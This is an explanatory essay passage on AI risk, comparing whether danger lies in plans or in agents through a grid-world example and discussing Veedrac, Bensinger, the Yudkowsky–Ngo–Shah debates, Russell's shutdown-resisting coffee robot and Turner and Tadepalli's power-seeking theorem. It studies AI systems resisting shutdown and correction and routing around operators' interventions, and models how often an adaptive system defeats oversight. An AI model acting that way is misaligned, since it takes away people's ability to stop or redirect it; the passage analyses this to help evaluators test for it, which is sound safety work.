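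Delays and changed friction alter the effects of the robot's commands, much as swapping left and right does on the grid. But the models are not told about these changes, and their weights stay fixed. None of the 22 disturbances changes the goal, so a model could keep its full score on all of them and still, like the state table, head for the old target after someone chose a new one.

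## Which verdict matters for risk

Suppose the piece causes harm when it reaches (5,5). The script, the state table and the planner cause the same harm on every undisturbed run, so they are equally dangerous by the outcome score. If somebody changes the rules to stop the piece, only the planner is likely to find another way there, and only the planner counts as an agent under causal agent discovery. People who study risks from advanced AI have defended both verdicts, usually in a dispute about whether the danger lies in plans or in agents.

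### Danger in the plan

Harm happens in the actual environment, not in the altered ones that a causal test compares with it. If a dam's control program contains a stored sequence of commands that opens every gate at midnight, and nobody notices in time, the valley floods. The flood is just as harmful to the people downstream even though the program would have sent the same commands if those commands had closed the gates instead.

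In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tells a story about a text predictor that its owner has made as unlike an agent as possible. It has no goals, has no memory between uses, and can't carry a thought further than a person could in about ten seconds. The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

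The model in this story has no hidden motive. Training made it good at finding effective answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is one. If the owner runs the program, it might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, successive copies add error handling, a shared database and better coordination, until the system improves itself and pursues paperclips without limit. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it can recommend calling another model. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that agents are just the most effective tool available.

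Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more general argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He thinks the danger lies in action sequences "that push the world toward some sufficiently-hard-to-reach state", and that people are mistaken to blame something murky about "agents". The outcome score roughly measures how hard a state is to reach.

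Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with length affecting the odds, and knowing only that the plan would succeed in producing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A task that hard usually requires knowledge and technology with many other dangerous uses. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are a possible threat and are made of usable material.

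One weakness of the argument is that a short plan for such a hard task might tell its reader to build a powerful AI and do what it recommends. The plan would still be deadly, but the AI that did the killing would be a planner. Another weakness is that trained systems don't produce random plans. Bensinger thinks their plans are closer to random ones than to those of brilliant humans, though he grants that neither is a good approximation.

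Yudkowsky took a similar position in a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. It would reason about how to reach goals but wouldn't use that reasoning to choose actions in the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system might be somewhat safer, but said it would produce dangerous plans, with no change to its internals, if somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation. He thought the danger lay in the work of finding plans, however the system does it. A speaker named John in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise thinks the problem is in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", though people look for it in the AI that decides things.

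Shah raised a practical objection when he and Yudkowsky continued the debate that November. If a system only proposes plans, people have to carry them out, so a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. Such systems would therefore have to be more intelligent before they became lethal, and people might get enough useful work from them first. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could check the plans that matter. His example is instructions for tiny machines that put trillions of atoms in place, which would run to megabytes.

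Both may be right, about plans of different sizes. Anyone with a correct map can check RRRRRUUUUU in a few seconds. Veedrac also concedes that people hold back more easily when no agent is involved. In the story's real ending, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it, which Veedrac says would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get it run.

### How much a plan must foresee

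The usual reply to these arguments is that the world is full of obstacles, and a fixed plan fails at the first one its writer didn't foresee. A single obstacle on (5,0) makes both the script and the state table fail. The script ends at (4,5), and the table repeats "right" at (4,0) until its moves run out.

Nate Soares, who moderated the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate, responds to this in his notes on it. He imagines a plan for founding a company that makes whoever follows it rich almost every time. Such a plan must include instructions for recognizing competitors and responding to whatever they do. If it works in a wide variety of situations, it must contain ways to correct course. Soares also counts an AI that makes new plans as it goes along as a plan in this sense. He says its task is easier, since it only has to deal with problems that are starting to appear.

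On this usage, the planner is a powerful plan and the script isn't. The argument that plans are dangerous therefore supports the outcome score only if the score covers environments in which people push back. Yudkowsky, who believes that plans are dangerous, makes much the same point about rulebooks. He thinks a book of regulations that worked as well as a general intelligence would need an unmanageably vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". This is the same argument as the one about the size of wide tables.

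*Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, a thought experiment on the AI safety and mathematics reference site Arbital, shows what a fixed plan would need to be as dangerous as a planner. It describes a machine with no mind or intentions that always outputs the action that will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine is more powerful than any real intelligence. For example, it could immediately output a 4096-bit encryption key, because the right key is the output that works.

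Such a machine would never need to adapt, because its output would already account for every obstacle. The ordinary script is fragile because its writer lacked information, not because its moves are fixed. If the writer had known that left and right would swap after move 3, they would have written RRRLLUUUUU, which reaches (5,5) on time.

Fixed plans are therefore most dangerous when their writer has little to foresee. The dam program needs only a few minutes without interference. A ten-year plan that affects many people who would object to it gives them far more opportunities to do something its writer didn't expect.

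This also helps with a dispute about Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy calls the claim that agency is independent of optimization power "clearly false" under any reasonable definitions. On one small task, the script and the planner both score 12.02 bits, so the score doesn't depend on agency. But the commenter has a point over a large range of rules and targets, where only an adaptive system or an impossibly large table could keep scoring highly. *Agents are dangerous* takes a middle position, treating all optimization as potentially dangerous and agents as more so, because an agent can apply its general-purpose search to anything its model of the world covers.

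### Resistance to correction

The best-known reason to worry about agents in particular is that they may work around attempts to stop them. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that describes the table-driven agent, imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, it has a reason to stop people switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

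The causal verdict matters for risk because it predicts what a system will do after something has changed. A record of a robot's coffee deliveries doesn't show whether the robot would resist the off switch or ignore it. Causal agent discovery tests for that difference.

Soares explains the problem with the example of a laser. To hit a small, distant target, a system must refocus the beam if there is fog and redirect it if there are mirrors. In this analogy, shutting down an AI scatters the beam, and trying to give it a different goal puts up a mirror. People want the system to correct for every disturbance except their own. On the grid, the planner computes a route around (5,0) whether an operator blocked the square to stop it or a rock fell there.

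A defender of the outcome score can reply that a table with the right extra rows matches the planner. Suppose the policies know where any obstacles are before the run starts. The state table's 35 rows send the piece right and then up. Ten more rows could send it up and then right whenever an obstacle lies on the first route. The two routes share only the start and target cells, so this 45-row table gets round any single obstacle, as the planner does.

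Adding two obstacles distinguishes the policies. The 6 by 6 block has 34 cells besides the start and the target, so there are 561 ways to place them. The table shows how many placements stop each policy.

| Policy | Placements that stop it | Success if the placement is random |
|---|---|---|
| Script or state table | 261 | 53.5% |
| Table with 45 rows | 81 | 85.6% |
| Planner | 2 | 99.6% |

The 45-row table fails only if obstacles block all of its routes. The planner fails only if obstacles cover both cells next to the start or both cells next to the target. An operator who knows this can stop all four policies with either of those placements.

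Kenton and colleagues' procedure could still tell the 45-row table from the planner, because the table would keep switching routes even if its moves had no effect. That distinction doesn't help an operator who has just placed a single obstacle and watched the table avoid it.

### Retargetable decision-makers

A theorem explains how far the coffee robot's behaviour generalizes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider anything that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and chooses among outcomes, and ask which outcomes it would choose under most settings.

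In the Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can end up with either an apple or a cherry if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a Pac-Man who maximizes utility stays alive in the other four, although none of the six assigns utility to survival itself.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that maximizing isn't necessary. They call a decision-maker retargetable from death to survival if some fixed rearrangement of its settings, such as swapping the utilities of death and the apple, turns every setting under which it prefers death into one under which it prefers survival. In the simplest version of the theorem, at least as many rearrangements of any given setting favour survival as favour death. Under a stronger condition, where each setting that favours death corresponds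 to n settings that favour survival, the ratio is at least n to 1.

The condition is easy to meet. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The counterexample, called "stubborn", chooses death under every setting.

A finished table resembles the stubborn function in that it cannot be retargeted. The state table goes to (5,5) whatever target anyone names. Under the formal definition, however, a table that always chose survival would count as retargetable, because it has no settings that favour death and so none to convert. The definition doesn't test for adaptation, and a theorem about what happens under most settings reveals little about a policy that behaves the same under all of them.

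The theorem is more informative about the process that makes the tables. A search program that receives utilities and writes a one-row table for Pac-Man's first move is retargetable, and the move is "right" in four of its six possible tables. Turner and Tadepalli apply their results to reinforcement learning in the same way, treating the reward function as the setting and the trained policy as the result. A frozen policy can therefore avoid death because of how training selected it, even though it responds to nothing and would run into the ghost if the ghost moved to the right-hand side.

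How worrying this is depends on how people choose settings. The theorem weights every rearrangement equally, but a designer picks a reward on purpose, so four out of six is not the probability that a real system will seek to survive. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a trained system may not be pursuing its reward function at all. They speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, and that the systems these methods produce would eventually take power from people.

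### What adaptation adds to the danger

A small model shows when the two verdicts lead to different estimates of risk. Let q be the probability that people intervene in a way that would stop a policy that carried on as before, and r the share of those interventions that an adaptive system gets round. Assume every policy reaches its harmful target if nobody intervenes.

The finished table succeeds with probability 1 − q. The adaptive system fails only if people intervene in a way it can't get round, which has probability q(1 − r). Its probability of success is therefore 1 − q(1 − r), which is higher than the table's by qr.

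| q | r | Finished table | Adaptive system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If nobody is going to intervene, the outcome score is enough to judge the risk, whether or not the system is an agent. The dam program at midnight is close to this case. If people are likely to intervene and the adaptive system would get around most interventions, it poses a very different risk from the lookup table, even though their scores are equal.

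In the model, if people work harder at oversight and raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, the table's chance of success falls by 40 percentage points, but the adaptive system's falls by only 4. To make the adaptive system safer, people have to reduce r by finding interventions that it can't get round.

The share r describes results, so it applies to a wide table as well as to a planner. With two random obstacles on the grid, q is 261/561, or 0.47. The planner's r is 259/261, or 0.99, and the 45-row table's is 180/261, or 0.69. An operator who wants to know the chance of stopping the piece needs these numbers. Knowing whether the policy computes its route is useful mainly for predicting r for interventions nobody has tried yet.

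r also depends on what the system finds out. If the planner never learns about the obstacles, it walks into them, and its r is zero. Causal agent discovery requires that a system can learn of each change, so a system can qualify as an agent because of abilities it couldn't use against an unannounced intervention. But a system that observes the results of its own moves may discover the change on its own if it has spare moves.

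If the adaptive system sometimes fails even on undisturbed runs, the table can be the more dangerous of the two. Suppose the table still succeeds on every undisturbed run but the adaptive system succeeds on only 60% of them. The adaptive system's overall chance of success is then 0.6 × (1 − q(1 − r)). With r = 0.9, it is more dangerous than the table only if q exceeds about 0.43. This is plausible, because on Raffin and colleagues' real robot the fixed sine waves walked much faster than the controller that used its sensors.

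### Repeated attempts

Most harmful plans don't have to work the first time. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the chance of at least one success in five attempts depends on how long an intervention lasts. In the third column below, each attempt has an independent chance of meeting an intervention. In the fourth, the first intervention stays in place for all later attempts.

| Policy | One attempt | Five attempts, interventions last for one attempt | Five attempts, the first intervention stays |
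|---|---|---|---|
| Finished table | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive system | 0.95 | Over 0.999 | 0.95 |

If each intervention is temporary, a lookup table that tries again is almost as dangerous as an adaptive system, at least for harm that only has to happen once. If people leave the obstacle in place, trying again does not help, because a lasting intervention changes the rules and a finished table cannot adapt to the change.

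The table's maker may update it after failures. Suppose there are ten kinds of intervention, each lasting one attempt, and people use each with probability 0.05 per attempt, which again makes q = 0.5. The adaptive system can get around nine of them, and nothing can get around the tenth. The table starts with no rows for any of them. After each failure, the maker works out what went wrong and adds the missing rows if any would help.

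On attempt t, the table fails if people use the tenth kind, or if they use one of the other nine for the first time. The maker hasn't yet seen a given kind with probability 0.95^(t−1), so the table's chance of success is

0.95 − 0.45 × 0.95^(t−1).

The table's chance of success is 0.50 on the first attempt, 0.67 on the tenth, 0.78 on the twentieth and 0.91 on the fiftieth. It approaches but never exceeds the adaptive system's 0.95. Over an unlimited number of attempts, the table fails on average nine more times than the adaptive system, once for each kind of intervention its maker has to learn about.

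Whether nine extra failures matter depends on the harm. A fraudster with a table of scam messages can tolerate them, but someone who would be arrested after the first failure is left with the table's 0.50 chance of success. A maker who can simulate the interventions may go through all nine failures in private and release a table that starts with a 0.95 chance.

### Which changes to test

An evaluator should first check whether a system reaches harmful outcomes when nobody interferes, and should not discount the result because the system fails a test for agency. If the system does reach them, the evaluator should then estimate r, which requires the right perturbations.

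The interventions that matter for assessing risk are the ones people would actually use, such as blocking a route, withdrawing access, cutting power, or giving a new instruction. Blurred images and random pushes show how a system copes with accidents. A system can withstand all of those and still be stopped by a locked door, or it can fail under them and still get past the door. Because r can differ greatly between interventions, an average over many kinds may hide the one that works.

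The three levels of adaptation that Miehling and colleagues described in 2025 suggest how to vary a test's difficulty. An evaluator can disturb a single action, make a familiar technique stop working, or rule out the whole strategy. The 45-row table can handle the second change because its writer stored one alternative technique, but it has no other option if obstacles block both of its routes.

How long the change lasts and whether the system gets notice of it also matter. An operator who plans to cut off access without warning should test the system without warning, because a system that fails without notice may succeed with it. An evaluator who wants to know the worst the system could do should give it notice and extra time. Either way, the test is informative only if the system's old behaviour would have failed under the new conditions.

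Some of the interventions should be ones the maker has never seen, because a maker who knows the test can add rows for it. Suppose a table covers 90% of the possible interventions and an evaluator picks some at random without telling the maker. The table passes a single test with probability 0.9 and 20 tests with probability 0.12. It takes 44 tests to bring the probability below 1%. This assumes the evaluator can list the possible interventions, which is feasible on the grid but much harder for a system that acts on the internet.

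The experiment in which Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door but left the key is a useful model for a different kind of test, which removes the reason for a behaviour and checks whether the behaviour stops. If a system routes around a blocked connection even when reaching the other side no longer helps it do its task, it may be following a stored habit. If it stops, the detour was a means to an end, and the system may find other means when that detour is blocked too. The language model in that experiment collected the useless key only some of the time, so a single run wouldn't be enough to tell.

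Records of normal operation can't replace these tests, because Bellot and colleagues found limits on predicting behaviour in new environments. Yudkowsky made a related point to Shah about safety training. He expects the ability to reach goals to carry over from safe, easy tasks to dangerous ones, but not the willingness to accept correction. Shah didn't see strong reasons to expect either success or failure there. Testing how a system responds to correction on tasks as close as possible to the dangerous ones, without risking damage, would give evidence about their disagreement.

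### When to assess the maker as well

Testing only the finished table is enough if nobody will rewrite it before it can do harm, as with the dam program. The evaluator can treat r as a fixed number and look for interventions that the rows don't cover.

If the maker is still at work, the risk depends on how quickly the maker can respond compared with how quickly people can find a new intervention. A maker who needs a year to replace a table that people can block within a day poses little more risk than the table does. If the maker needs only an hour, the table and its maker together behave like a planner, even though no single table adapts. The evaluator should then test the pair by repeating an intervention across several versions of the table and recording how quickly it stops working.

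Yudkowsky's cat example in the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate shows why looking inside the product of optimization is not enough. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts many small parts of its brain. Later the cat may use those parts as stored responses, without searching at that moment. They all contribute to catching mice because earlier failures shaped them. An observer who examined the neurons one by one might find nothing that pursues mice, and would miss the learning loop that makes the cat better at catching them.

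The same applies to AI systems whose developers retrain them on records of use. Each version may have frozen weights and fail every test for adaptation run between two updates. But if the records include attempts that people blocked, and training rewards whatever succeeds, the next version may get past the block. An evaluator who tests only one version would measure an r of zero, even though the intervention will work for only a few more weeks.
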